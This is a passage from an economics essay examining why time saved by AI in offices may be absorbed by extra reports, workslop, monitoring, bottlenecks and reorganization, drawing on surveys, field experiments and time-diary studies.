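Suppose a firm produces 10 reports a month. Each takes 4 hours to write, and five people each spend an hour reading it. AI then cuts the writing time to 1 hour but doesn't change the reading time.

| Reports a month | Writing (hours) | Reading (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, without AI | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 10, with AI | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 15, with AI | 15 | 75 | 90 |
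| 25, with AI | 25 | 125 | 150 |

At 10 reports, the firm spends a third less time on reports than it did before it had AI. At 15 it saves nothing, and at 25 it spends two thirds more time than before. Even at 25 reports, the writers spend 25 hours instead of 40. A survey of writers would therefore show that AI saves them time, but it would leave out the 75 extra hours that readers spend.

Volume may rise this much because the person who requests a report doesn't have to give up her team's time to read it. If her team writes it, AI cuts their time per report from 4 hours to 1, while the firm's total, including reading, falls only from 9 hours to 6. How many more reports she requests depends on her elasticity of demand, here the percentage by which requests rise when her team's hours per report fall by 1%. At a constant elasticity of 0.29, the volume rises from 10 reports to 15, which wipes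 out the firm's time saving, and at 0.66 it rises to 25. If she had to give up the readers' hours as well, the elasticity would have to reach 1 before the saving disappeared. A fairly modest elasticity is therefore enough to eliminate the saving, as long as other people do the reading.

If readers also use AI, and summaries halve their reading time, 25 reports a month take 87.5 hours, almost exactly as long as 10 took at the start. The firm has then bought two AI tools and its staff spend about as much time on reports as before, so whether it has gained anything depends on what the 15 additional reports are worth.

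### What happened when a firm cut its quota

Gong and colleagues come closest to measuring the burden of a task that managers imposed. The company's headquarters halved the monthly target of 200 queries after branches complained that meeting it took too much time. Headquarters had not looked at what employees were typing, so it did not know how much was padding. Some branches took the memo announcing the change for a guideline. In December, five months after headquarters had concluded that the old target was too high, 15 of the 42 branches in the study were still enforcing it.

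Where the target fell, employees sent 29 fewer queries a month on average. Most of the lost queries were repeated or off-task, and the number with the top relevance score rose by more than 11. Under the old target, employees had rushed to catch up at the end of the month, sending 7–8% of the month's queries on each of the last few working days, compared with about 3% a day in the first half. The rush eased under the new target.

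The 7% rise in sales is less certain than the fall in queries. It comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and the margin of error runs from about 1% to 13%. If a query took five minutes, 29 of them would take about two and a half hours, or 1.5% of a working month, so free time probably explains only part of the rise. Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople may also have used AI better or lost less selling time at the end of the month, but their data cannot separate these causes.

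The quota shows that senior managers can order unnecessary work without realizing it is unnecessary, and have trouble stopping it after they change their minds. But the company imposed the quota to make people start using AI, before most of them had saved any time, so it does not show that such work fills saved hours.

Other firms have set similar targets. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce set a minimum monthly spend on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The paper's data come from 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools and had no such target. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, she made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code). Up to two fifths of the tokens did not vary with commits. Some of those tokens went to research, planning and other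 work that a code repository does not record, and some were probably wasted, but a token count does not distinguish between the two.

### Workslop

Evidence on documents comes mostly from people who receive them. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, introduced the word "workslop" for AI-made content that looks like good work but does little to advance the task, leaving the recipient to finish it. They surveyed American office workers in a project by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University. Fortune (2025) reported that 40% of 1,150 respondents had received workslop in the previous month and had spent just under two hours dealing with each instance. Of them, 18% had received it from direct reports and 16% from managers. BetterUp, which gives the sample as 1,004, adds that managers were more likely than other staff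 to receive it (54% against 38.5%).

The two-hour figure overstates how much time AI wastes. People wrote poor memos, slides and emails before AI, as Axios noted in *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). One of the researchers told AB magazine, an accountancy publication, that each instance took about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the magazine's estimate of the annual cost to a company of 10,000 people from more than $9 million to about $1.5 million. But the smaller figure is right only if AI has not increased the number of bad documents. If a document exists only because AI made it easy to produce, AI accounts for the full two hours its recipient spends on it.

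*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the same research in which 38% of workers received workslop and estimated spending 3.4 hours a month on it. At that rate, the firm of 100 people would lose about 30 of its 200 saved hours each week, or about 5 if only the additional 20 minutes per document are counted.

Recipients can also be wrong about where a document came from, as the consulting managers often were about the students' briefs. Some of what people call workslop is probably bad writing a colleague did without AI.

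Surveys inside two technology companies are consistent with BetterUp's. At JetBrains, 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had made, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among everyone else. Technical staff also reported that coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, saved them a median of 10 hours a week. That question covered only a person's own tool, so calculating the net savings would require subtracting the hours that colleagues lost. Employees volunteered for the survey, and the company sells AI tools, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

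Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft staff what counted as good and bad practice when a co-worker's AI-assisted work reached them. In 18.9% of the answers, AI had moved work downstream to the recipient, who had to check claims, cut padding or redo the task. One respondent's colleague used AI to summarize a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct. The question was open-ended, so the 18.9% includes only people who thought to mention the problem, and the true share who have met it could be much higher. Some respondents blamed their employers for requiring or rewarding AI use. One reported putting work through AI, as colleagues did, because management told them to. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, likewise call workslop a failure of management, not of the technology.

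In both the BetterUp and JetBrains surveys, the people in charge receive more of this material than anyone else. That counts somewhat against the view that managers absorb the gain, because a manager who has to read her team's padded reports has a reason to ask for fewer. This doesn't apply when the reports go to readers in other departments.

These surveys describe documents people received, but none counts how many they would have received without AI. A large field experiment, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), measured volume more directly. Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton gave randomly chosen workers, among some 7,000 at 66 firms, an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two hours a week less on email, and the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks they did. So the saved time did not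 immediately turn into more internal work. But the assistant went to scattered individuals whose bosses and colleagues mostly worked as before, and a manager is more likely to ask for more reports once she knows everyone can write them quickly.

### When internal work is worth its cost

Much internal work is useful. An audit trail helps a bank meet its regulator's requirements, a design review catches a fault before customers do, and a meeting can stop two teams from building the same thing. If such work was too expensive before AI, a firm that now does more of it is making a sensible choice, even if its measured productivity does not rise for a while. At JetBrains, 44 people described work they had done in the past month only because they had an AI agent. A quarter of them described tasks they would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else, and a fifth described internal tools. Danish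 workers have reported that AI itself creates some of the new work.

Spare time can also lead to new ideas. For *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed 264 departments in two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking how much a department's output would suffer if its people had to spend a tenth of their time on something unrelated, or if its budget fell by a tenth. Innovation was highest in departments with a moderate amount of slack and lower at either extreme. Departments with too little slack couldn't risk experiments that might fail, while those with too much didn't stop the bad ones. The study compares departments at one moment, so it can't rule out that innovative departments attract a certain level of funding.

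The inverted U supports leaving some of the gain hidden as free time, but it doesn't support managers who absorb the gain with more internal work. An engineer with three free hours can use them to experiment. If her manager fills them with status updates, the firm pays the same wages and gets no experiments. A firm that was already short of slack would benefit most from leaving saved time unassigned.

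The simplest way to tell whether internal work is useful is to stop doing it somewhere and see what happens, as the medical-device company did by accident. A firm could suspend half of its regular reports in randomly chosen departments, then compare errors, sales and delays with the other departments. If nobody asks for a missing report within three months, and no decision turns out differently, the report was probably unnecessary.

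Charging the readers' hours to the person who requests a report would also help, because the requester would then bear all 6 hours it takes instead of 1. This would work less well on Williamson's managers, who may be happy to spend the firm's money on looking important, unless the charge came out of a budget they would rather spend on something else.

Neither method suits work that guards against rare disasters. Suppose a monthly check prevents a $2 million loss that would otherwise have a 1% chance of happening each year. The check is worth $20,000 a year, but if the firm cancels it, there is a 99% chance that nothing will go wrong in the first year and the check will look like waste. A better test is to plant errors in the material and count how many the checkers catch. If they catch almost none, the check provides little protection, and using AI to do it faster would not make it more useful.

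## The view that competition and monitoring squeeze slack out

A firm that pays for reports nobody reads has higher costs than a rival that has stopped writing them. People who trust competition expect some firms to turn the hours AI saves into lower prices or better service, and to take customers from firms that let the hours go to leisure or paperwork. AI also helps employers see how hard people work, so even a firm with weak rivals can demand more. If both arguments hold, nearly all of the 200 hours saved in the firm of 100 people become extra output or fewer paid hours, and the pass-through share approaches 100%.

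### Selection among firms

The economist Armen Alchian set out the first argument in 1950, in "Uncertainty, Evolution and Economic Theory". He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Someone who knew where the stations were could predict which road would still carry traffic, even though the travellers had chosen blindly. Alchian thought the same was true of firms. By his reasoning, managers may use saved hours well through luck, imitation or calculation, and the firms that remain after some years will mostly be those whose managers did.

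Milton Friedman used similar reasoning in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953) to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that a business whose behavior happens to roughly maximize profit earns the money to grow, while one whose behavior doesn't loses money and survives only as long as outsiders keep funding it.

On this view, competition can remove slack even if no manager discovers the analyst's three free hours. Suppose two firms sell the same service for $100 a unit at a cost of $95, of which $57 is wages, and AI lets both do the work in 5% fewer hours, ignoring the price of the tools. The first firm cuts its paid hours, which lowers its cost by $2.85 a unit. It can drop its price to $97 and still earn $4.85 a unit, almost as much as before. The second firm lets its staff keep the time, so it earns only $2 a unit if it matches the new price. If AI later saves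 10% of hours, the first firm can charge $94.30 and earn $5 a unit, while the second loses 70 cents a unit at that price. A firm can therefore waste a small gain for years, but rivals can undercut it if the gain is large.

New firms add to the pressure. A start-up that hires 90 people to do work that used to take 100 leaves its staff no saved time to hide, and its managers don't have to work out which of an older firm's reports are unnecessary.

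Alchian's account leaves room for some slack, however. He wrote that firms need positive profits to survive, not the highest profits possible. In the example, the second firm stays in business with a profit of $2 a unit. Selection also works only among existing firms. If every firm in an industry lets its staff keep the time they save, the price stays at $100 and no firm fails. Leibenstein's model, in which each firm responds to the industry's average cost, can settle at such a point.

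Competition should also leave some of the leisure that workers value highly. The analyst who would give up $120 a week to keep her three hours costs her employer no more than a harder-working colleague if it pays her $120 less. A rival that wanted those hours would have to pay her the difference. Competitors therefore have a reason to eliminate only the leisure that costs a firm more than it is worth to the worker.

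### What better measurement does to effort

The second argument does not depend on rivals. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1987 how closely an employer should tie pay to results when it cannot see effort. In a simple version of their model, a worker's output is

x = ke + noise.

Here e is her effort and k is the value of what one unit of effort produces. The noise is everything else that affects her output, such as a bad month for sales or a run of difficult claims. It averages zero and has variance σ², so the larger σ² is, the less the employer can infer about her effort from her output. The employer sees only x and pays her a fixed sum plus a share β of x.

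Effort costs her ce²/2 in money terms, where c measures how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. She also dislikes pay that varies with luck. If r is her aversion to risk, this variation is as bad for her as a certain loss of rβ²σ²/2.

One more unit of effort earns her βk and costs her ce, so she works until the two are equal, at e = βk/c. The employer has to leave her as well off as she would be elsewhere, and therefore ends up paying for both her effort and her risk. It does best by choosing the β that maximizes output minus those two costs, ke − ce²/2 − rβ²σ²/2. Substituting βk/c for e and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

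β = k²/(k² + rcσ²).

Without noise, β is 1 and she receives the full value of any extra output. As noise becomes very large, β approaches 0 and she has little reason to exert herself. Few office workers receive a share of what they produce, so for them β stands for the rewards and penalties that depend on measured results, such as bonuses, promotions and the risk of dismissal.

AI can change the result in two ways. Monitoring software can reduce the noise, and a drafting tool can raise k. The table sets c at 1.

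| Case | k | rcσ² | β | Effort | Output | Pay to cover effort and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Better monitoring | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| More productive tool | 1.2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 0.61 |

Cutting the noise term from 1 to 0.25 raises effort by 60%. A tool that makes each unit of effort 20% more valuable raises effort by about 42%, because effort earns the worker more and the employer also ties pay more closely to results. Both changes together roughly double effort. The salaried worker in Suh and Oh's model, whose pay and quota stay the same, has a β of zero, so the same tool gives her no reason to exceed her quota.

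The worker in the table earns more in every later row but is no better off, because the extra pay only makes up for harder work and riskier income. The employer keeps the rest of the gain. If she could get a better job elsewhere, the employer would have to raise her fixed sum.

The model assumes that employer and worker both know k, so it leaves out the main reason the claims handler stays silent. Her insurer already counts her claims without error, but it doesn't know that each one now takes 15 minutes instead of 20. Software that timed her work on each claim might reveal this. The insurer could then raise her quota without paying her a bonus, and she would lose her free time. If she expected this, she could stretch each claim to 20 minutes, so the software would also have to distinguish working from waiting.

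A second assumption is that the employer measures what it wants. The Chinese medical-device company counted its employees' queries exactly, but some employees typed pointless ones to reach the quota. When a precise measure tracks the wrong activity, a higher β produces more of that activity.

### Longer hours in exposed jobs

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that AI makes people work more. It uses the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people to account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. The main sample covers 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 between 2004 and 2023 and excludes the technology sector. Multiplying each person's day by seven gave an average of 35.2 hours of work a week. This average includes people interviewed about a day off and some without a job.

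To test the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, the researchers compared diaries from 2022 and 2023. They ranked occupations by generative AI exposure, using an earlier study in which a language model judged which job tasks ChatGPT could help with. Weekly work rose by 3.75 hours more in jobs at the 75th percentile of exposure than in jobs at the 25th, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours more. The increase in work appeared only in occupations that averaged less than 45 hours a week in 2021.

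For the longer period, Jiang and colleagues instead measured exposure using roughly 9,000 of the most cited AI patents since 2000. A language model scored how closely each patent matched the tasks of each occupation. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure again went with longer hours, this time 2.25 more a week. Managers and analysts rank high on exposure and may work long weeks regardless of AI, which would explain part of that gap. When the researchers compared each occupation with itself over time, the figure fell to 1.15 hours.

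Their other results are consistent with the example of the worker in the table, who earns more without being better off. Hourly wages rose in occupations that AI mostly complemented. But on Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, people in more exposed occupations rated their jobs slightly lower, by 0.026 points on a five-point scale for a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure. They also complained of surveillance about 9% more often.

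### Monitoring and bargaining power

To test monitoring on its own, Jiang and colleagues used the sudden move to remote work in 2020. For 65 occupations that people could do from home, they had a language model rate how much AI could help an employer direct, evaluate and discipline workers. Across all occupations, travel agents and credit analysts rated near the top and clergy and dancers near the bottom. From 2020 on, employees in the remote-capable jobs worked 2.2 more hours a week for each interquartile increase in the rating, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 4.2 hours.

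Self-employed people have no boss to monitor them, so the model predicts no such effect for them, and the researchers found none. They treat this as support for the monitoring explanation, but they had only 644 diaries from self-employed people, against 10,238 from employees. The margin of error for the self-employed is roughly 20 hours a week in either direction. The test could not have detected an effect the size of the employees' 2.2 hours, so the comparison adds almost no evidence. The rating also measures how useful monitoring software could be in a job, and the test has no data on which employers installed any.

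The results on bargaining power are more informative, partly because they complicate the claim that competition squeezes slack out. The link between AI and longer hours was weaker where many employers competed for the same workers, which puts workers in a strong position. Jiang and colleagues measured this with each firm's share of local jobs and with the number of vacancies per existing job. Strong bargaining power reduced the effect on hours of an interquartile increase in how far AI complements the job by 0.75 hours on the first measure, roughly halving it, and by 2.9 hours on the second. People in more exposed occupations were also more likely to leave for a larger firm or a more senior role, so some of them had alternatives.

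Competition for customers had the opposite effect. In industries where a few firms held most of the sales, the increase in work hours was 1.55 hours smaller, which cancelled it out. A second measure, based on how similar firms' products are, pointed the same way, but that result could be due to chance. Firms that face little competition may have extra profit to share with their workers, who take some of it as free time. Competition for customers therefore seems to reduce slack, while competition for staff seems to protect it. Some firms face both, such as a software firm in a city with many others.

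### How far the diaries can be trusted

The 3.75-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with how few people used these tools in 2023. Suppose 37% of workers in the more exposed jobs used them, the share Suh and Oh found among all Korean workers two years later, and nobody in the less exposed jobs did. If users account for the whole difference, each user would have had to work ten more hours a week. The margin of error runs from about 1 hour to 6.6, and the low end is far easier to believe.

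Changes in remote work probably also contributed to the rise in hours. The jobs most exposed to ChatGPT are largely desk jobs, many of which people can do at home, and employers were still changing their remote work rules in 2023. Jiang and colleagues controlled for differences between industries and states in each year, but those controls would not account for a change that affected desk jobs across all industries. With one year of diaries on either side of ChatGPT's release, the test also cannot show whether hours in those jobs were already rising.

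Both exposure measures are based on what AI could do in an occupation, not on whether the person who filled in the diary had ever used a chatbot. The patent measure is also less useful for studying office AI since 2022, because most of the patents describe older technology, such as product recommendations and handwriting recognition. The 2004–2023 results may therefore be good evidence about computers in general but weak evidence about language models.

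Even if AI lengthened the working week, firms may have gained little from it. Jiang and colleagues report that firms with more exposed workforces had higher sales per employee and higher returns on assets. Each extra hour of weekly work was associated with a return on assets 0.26 percentage points higher. But they predicted those hours from AI exposure instead of observing them in each firm, so the higher returns may come partly or wholly from something else that exposed firms have in common.

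Sales per employee also rise when people work longer. Suppose salaried employees on 40-hour contracts each work two extra unpaid hours a week and sell 5% more. Output per paid hour rises by 5%, although output per hour worked stays the same. If they spend the two hours on reports for head office instead, the firm has longer days and no extra output, which the view that managers absorb the gain would also predict.

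### A company where people took on more work unasked

Ranganathan and Ye (2026) describe people who gave up their free time without being told to in their Harvard Business Review article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. From April to December 2025, Ye observed work at an American technology company of about 200 people, attended meetings and discussed with more than 40 employees how their work had changed. According to the article, the company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

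Employees took on tasks they would once have left to a colleague or not attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, just before meetings and in the evening. They also ran several jobs at once, with AI agents working in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognized the pattern from his own work and called the boost to his productivity exhausting.

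Monitoring and competition play little part in this account. Workers did more because they found it satisfying. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said that extra output people first offer freely can become what others expect of them, which pushes them to do more still. This is the ratchet effect, though these workers did not see it coming. The claims handler avoids it by keeping quiet about her ten hours, while the people at this company revealed their spare hours by filling them with more work.

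Ye also told Counts that people enjoyed the momentum while prompting, but sometimes described feeling busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. She expects constant switching and lost rest to impair judgment and cause mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group study in which intense oversight of AI tools worsened mental fatigue. If the pace leads to errors and resignations, some of the lost breaks were never slack under Cyert and March's definition, since the firm needed them to keep its people.

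The study gives good evidence of what people did all day but weak evidence of how common that behavior is. Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group and did not set out to measure output. The company they studied sells technology and its staff took to the tools readily, whereas most employees at the Chinese medical-device company did not use the assistant in its first month. Staff at a small technology firm may also expect a reward for visible initiative, which would give them a higher β than an insurance clerk.

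### How days can get longer while people relax more at work

Jiang and colleagues' diary results could hold for the same person as Suh and Oh's, although the two seem to conflict because Suh and Oh's Korean respondents worked less on their main tasks and spent more of their time at work on leisure. For example, someone might be at work for 40 hours a week, working actively for 36 and relaxing for 4. With AI, her old tasks take 3.8% less time, or 34.6 hours, but she takes on new tasks that need 2.2 hours. Leisure rises by 1.3 percentage points, from 10% to 11.3% of her time at work. Her week now lasts 41.5 hours, with 36.8 hours of active work and 4.7 hours of leisure, both more than before.

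She would probably record nearly all of the 41.5 hours as work in a diary, because few people list ten minutes spent reading the news at their desk. Jiang and colleagues leave out socializing at work when people report it, but they count waiting and meals that are part of the job. They use the length of the workday as a proxy for effort. That may be reasonable for a warehouse worker on a timed shift, but for an analyst who can finish a report in one hour instead of four, it mostly measures how long she was at work.

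The two studies may also describe different kinds of workers. A Korean clerk with a fixed salary and a fixed quota has reason to finish early and rest, while an American consultant hoping for promotion has reason to take on another client. The diaries end in 2023 and the Korean survey dates from the middle of 2025, when far more people had used the tools and had time to learn how much they could rest without being caught.

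Diaries can also miss extra effort. Sending a prompt over lunch takes a minute, and a diary kept in 15-minute blocks would still record that block as lunch. The people Ye watched could have lost most of their breaks without adding an hour to their recorded work week.

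## The view that there is little gain to capture yet

The 200 saved hours in the firm of 100 people were an assumption. If its staff had saved only 1.4% of their working time, as Suh and Oh found across all Korean workers, they would have saved 56 hours. Productivity would rise by 1.4% if the firm turned all of those hours into sales, but by only 0.2% if it turned 15% of them into sales, as in the original example. A 0.2% rise would be too small to notice among normal fluctuations in a business. Sceptics therefore see no need to explain flat productivity with idle workers or empire-building managers. They argue that checking AI's work uses up much of the time it saves, that slow steps elsewhere hold up the work, and that firms are still spending time on reorganizing.

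### Gross and net savings

The net saving from AI is the time it takes off the work itself (the gross saving) minus the time spent prompting, checking and correcting. Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to write a client summary. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 15 checking the draft. If the draft is usable, she finishes in 20 minutes and has saved 40. If it isn't, she writes the summary from scratch, which takes 80 minutes in all. When two drafts in three are usable, a summary takes her 40 minutes on average, a net saving of 20. When only one in three is usable, the average is 60 minutes and she saves nothing. If she remembers only the usable drafts, she will report a saving of 40 minutes in both cases.

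The Work AI Institute, which is sponsored by Glean, a company that sells AI, surveyed 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. According to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, respondents said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. The net saving is less than five hours if the 11 hours are a gross figure, or the full 11 if respondents had already subtracted that time. They also said that more than a third of their AI sessions failed outright.

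These workers are probably heavier users than most. The six hours made up 37% of their time with AI, so they must have spent about 16 hours a week on it. American employees averaged 1.8 hours in a December 2025 survey reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Glean also has an interest in the result. It sells a tool for searching a company's internal information, and one of the researchers on its survey blamed part of the waste on the time people spend gathering the right files.

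An experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, directly measured how long programming tasks took with and without AI, including the time spent prompting and correcting it. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still relevant because most surveys of saved time depend on people judging it correctly.

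Even the savings people report are small when a survey covers a range of jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that Danish chatbot users saved 2.8% of their working hours on average, or about 67 minutes of a 40-hour week. Experiments in the same occupations had often found gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard think those experiments concentrated on the jobs where chatbots help most, and that many workers elsewhere lacked the support the experiments provided. The experiments also measured gains on particular tasks rather than over the whole week. If a chatbot cuts the time a task takes by 15% and the task takes up a fifth of the week, the worker saves 3% of her week.

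### When another step sets the pace

A firm may not sell more even if the net saving on one task is large. Suppose a software team of 16 people builds features that each take 10 hours to specify (decide what the feature should do), 20 hours to code and 10 hours to review. Four people specify, eight code and four review. If each person works 40 hours a week, each group can handle 16 features a week. AI then halves the coding time.

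| Case | Features a week | Paid hours | Hours per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16 | 640 | 40 |
| AI halves coding time, roles unchanged | 16 | 640 | 40 |
| Spare coders also specify and review | 21 | 640 | 30 |
| Four coders leave | 16 | 480 | 30 |

The coders could now write 32 features a week, but the team still delivers 16, because their colleagues specify and review no more than before. If the coders could specify and review as well as their colleagues do, output would rise by a third. Even if coding took no time, output could at most double.

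If an owner made coders who were idle for half the week code all week, she would get features that nobody had asked for and nobody had time to review, even if she suspected them of keeping the time AI saved. But the slow steps do not explain why she still pays eight coders when four could do the work. If she let four go, output per paid hour would rise by a third with no extra sales. If she keeps them, the firm has 160 spare hours a week, which is slack even though the coders did nothing to create it.

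The bottleneck argument is stronger when the savings are spread across many people. If the same 160 hours came from 100 people who each saved about an hour and a half a week, the firm could not cut a job without first reorganizing the work of the whole group. Allas's ladder also includes this leak.

In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), an Axios article, the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that AI has made writing code faster but hasn't sped up figuring out what to do with it. Rob Hornby, who runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, describes companies that halt AI projects because they might be liable for mistakes, such as an agent spending a bank customer's money on something the customer didn't want. In those companies, the slow step is getting somebody to accept responsibility. Both men advise companies on changing how they work, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

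The economist Carl Benedikt Frey puts more weight on bottlenecks. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) notes that American output per hour grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. He expects a smaller gain from AI because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided.

Output can also rise suddenly when a bottleneck eases. If AI halved the time for coding and reviewing in the team of 16, output would stay at 16 features, because specifying would still limit it. If AI then halved specifying time as well, output would jump to 32. Someone tracking only output would attribute the whole gain to the specifying tool, although the coding and reviewing tools also saved time.

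### The productivity J-curve

When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count it as output of the company that built it. When the firm's own staff spend a month rewriting procedures around a new tool, they also create something of lasting value, but statisticians mostly leave it out of output while still counting the hours. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in a 2021 paper why this makes productivity look worse than it is when firms start to adopt a major technology. Later, the new procedures raise sales while staff spend fewer hours on them, so measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity. They called this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of it dips before it climbs.

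In the example below, staff spend part of their paid time over three years reorganizing for AI. The last column shows how fast measured productivity would grow if statisticians valued the reorganizing hours at what the same people could have produced in their ordinary work.

| Year | Share of hours spent reorganizing | Output per hour of ordinary work | Measured output per paid hour | Measured growth | Growth counting reorganization |
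|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5% | 102 | 96.9 | –3.1% | +2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 104 | 99.8 | +3.0% | +2.0% |
| 3 | 2% | 107 | 104.9 | +5.0% | +2.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 108 | 108 | +3.0% | +0.9% |

In year 1, AI makes ordinary work 2% more productive, but the firm's measured productivity falls by 3.1% because 5% of paid hours go to reorganizing. After two years, the firm has produced less in total than it would have without AI. By the end of year 3, its total output has just caught up, at about 301.6 compared with 300 without AI, although by then it produces almost 5% more per hour than at the start.

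Early in the J-curve, a firm that is investing well is hard to tell from one that is wasting time. Meetings about AI policy, staff training and new approval procedures might be part of the reorganization, or they might be the kind of internal work that Mills and Spencer describe. Either way, the hours are an absorbed gain for now. The difference shows only later, if the new procedures raise sales or lower costs. Because the J-curve fits any year of flat productivity, testing it requires knowing which firms invested and whether they did better afterwards.

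### What Danish pay records show

The most detailed evidence on the early years of chatbots is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later version of the paper with the 2.8% estimate. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the 2024 survey. They worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots could save time, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, teachers and software developers. The researchers linked the answers to administrative records of the workers' monthly earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT.

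Humlum and Vestergaard then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, adjusting for age, gender and experience. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, but that gap existed before ChatGPT and did not change afterwards. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. They also found no effect among daily users or among those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by the same amount as hours elsewhere, to within 2%. In the survey, 97.7% of users said AI had not affected their earnings.

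The method can detect real changes. Users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few people moved to affect the average.

The results show that firms did not respond to AI by cutting many paid hours, which counts against a strong version of the view that competition quickly removes slack. They do not rule out a gain from AI, because the company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard stopped in 2022. If a workplace had raised output by 5% with the same staff at the same pay, the hours and pay records would look the same. Recorded hours also may not reflect how hard people worked or what they worked on.

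Productivity gains were never likely to have much visible effect on pay. The 2025 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper, which used records up to June 2024, estimated that 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. If a worker who earns $1,000 a week becomes 2.8% more productive, their pay would rise by between $0.84 and $1.96 a week. Even with its narrower margin of error, that version could rule out only effects above 1%, or $10 a week, which is about five times the larger of those amounts.

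In the same surveys, 85% of chatbot users said they moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Some users must have given several answers, since the figures add up to more than 100%. The figures are shares of users, not of minutes, so someone who moved ten minutes to other tasks and kept fifty as a break could be counted in both groups. People may also hesitate to admit to breaks, even to a statistics office. Still, the figures suggest that workers don't mainly take the gain as leisure, and they differ from the Korean survey, in which leisure took up perhaps a third of the time saved.

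The "other tasks" could include superfluous work. In the survey, 8% of users in workplaces with no official AI initiative had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with 17–18% where employers promoted chatbots. About 42% of the new tasks involved generating content, 35% reviewing AI output or checking compliance, and 26% fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing usage policies.

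Some of this work fell on people who had saved no time with AI. Many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had new AI-related work.

Humlum and Vestergaard see the new tasks, the training and the flat pay as signs of a J-curve. But the new tasks probably took too little time to cause a visible dip. Suppose 18% of users had new tasks, a quarter of those users worked on fitting AI into the workplace, and each spent four hours a week on it. That would take about 0.5% of all users' time, a tenth of what the firm in the example spent in its first year. Training would add to the total, as would the time of managers and IT departments, which the survey did not cover.

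The Danish data end before AI agents came into wide use. A chatbot user in 2024 typically asked a question and used the answer, whereas an agent can write and test a program while its user works on something else. The JetBrains technical staff who estimated that coding agents saved them ten hours a week reported savings about nine times the Danish average. Programmers may gain more than other workers, and they may overestimate their savings, as the programmers METR studied did, but the gap is wide enough that results from 2024 are weak evidence about the most heavily affected jobs in 2026.

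### What executives report

Executives have a broader view of a firm than its workers do, though not necessarily a more accurate one. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the surveys, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not changed the volume of sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

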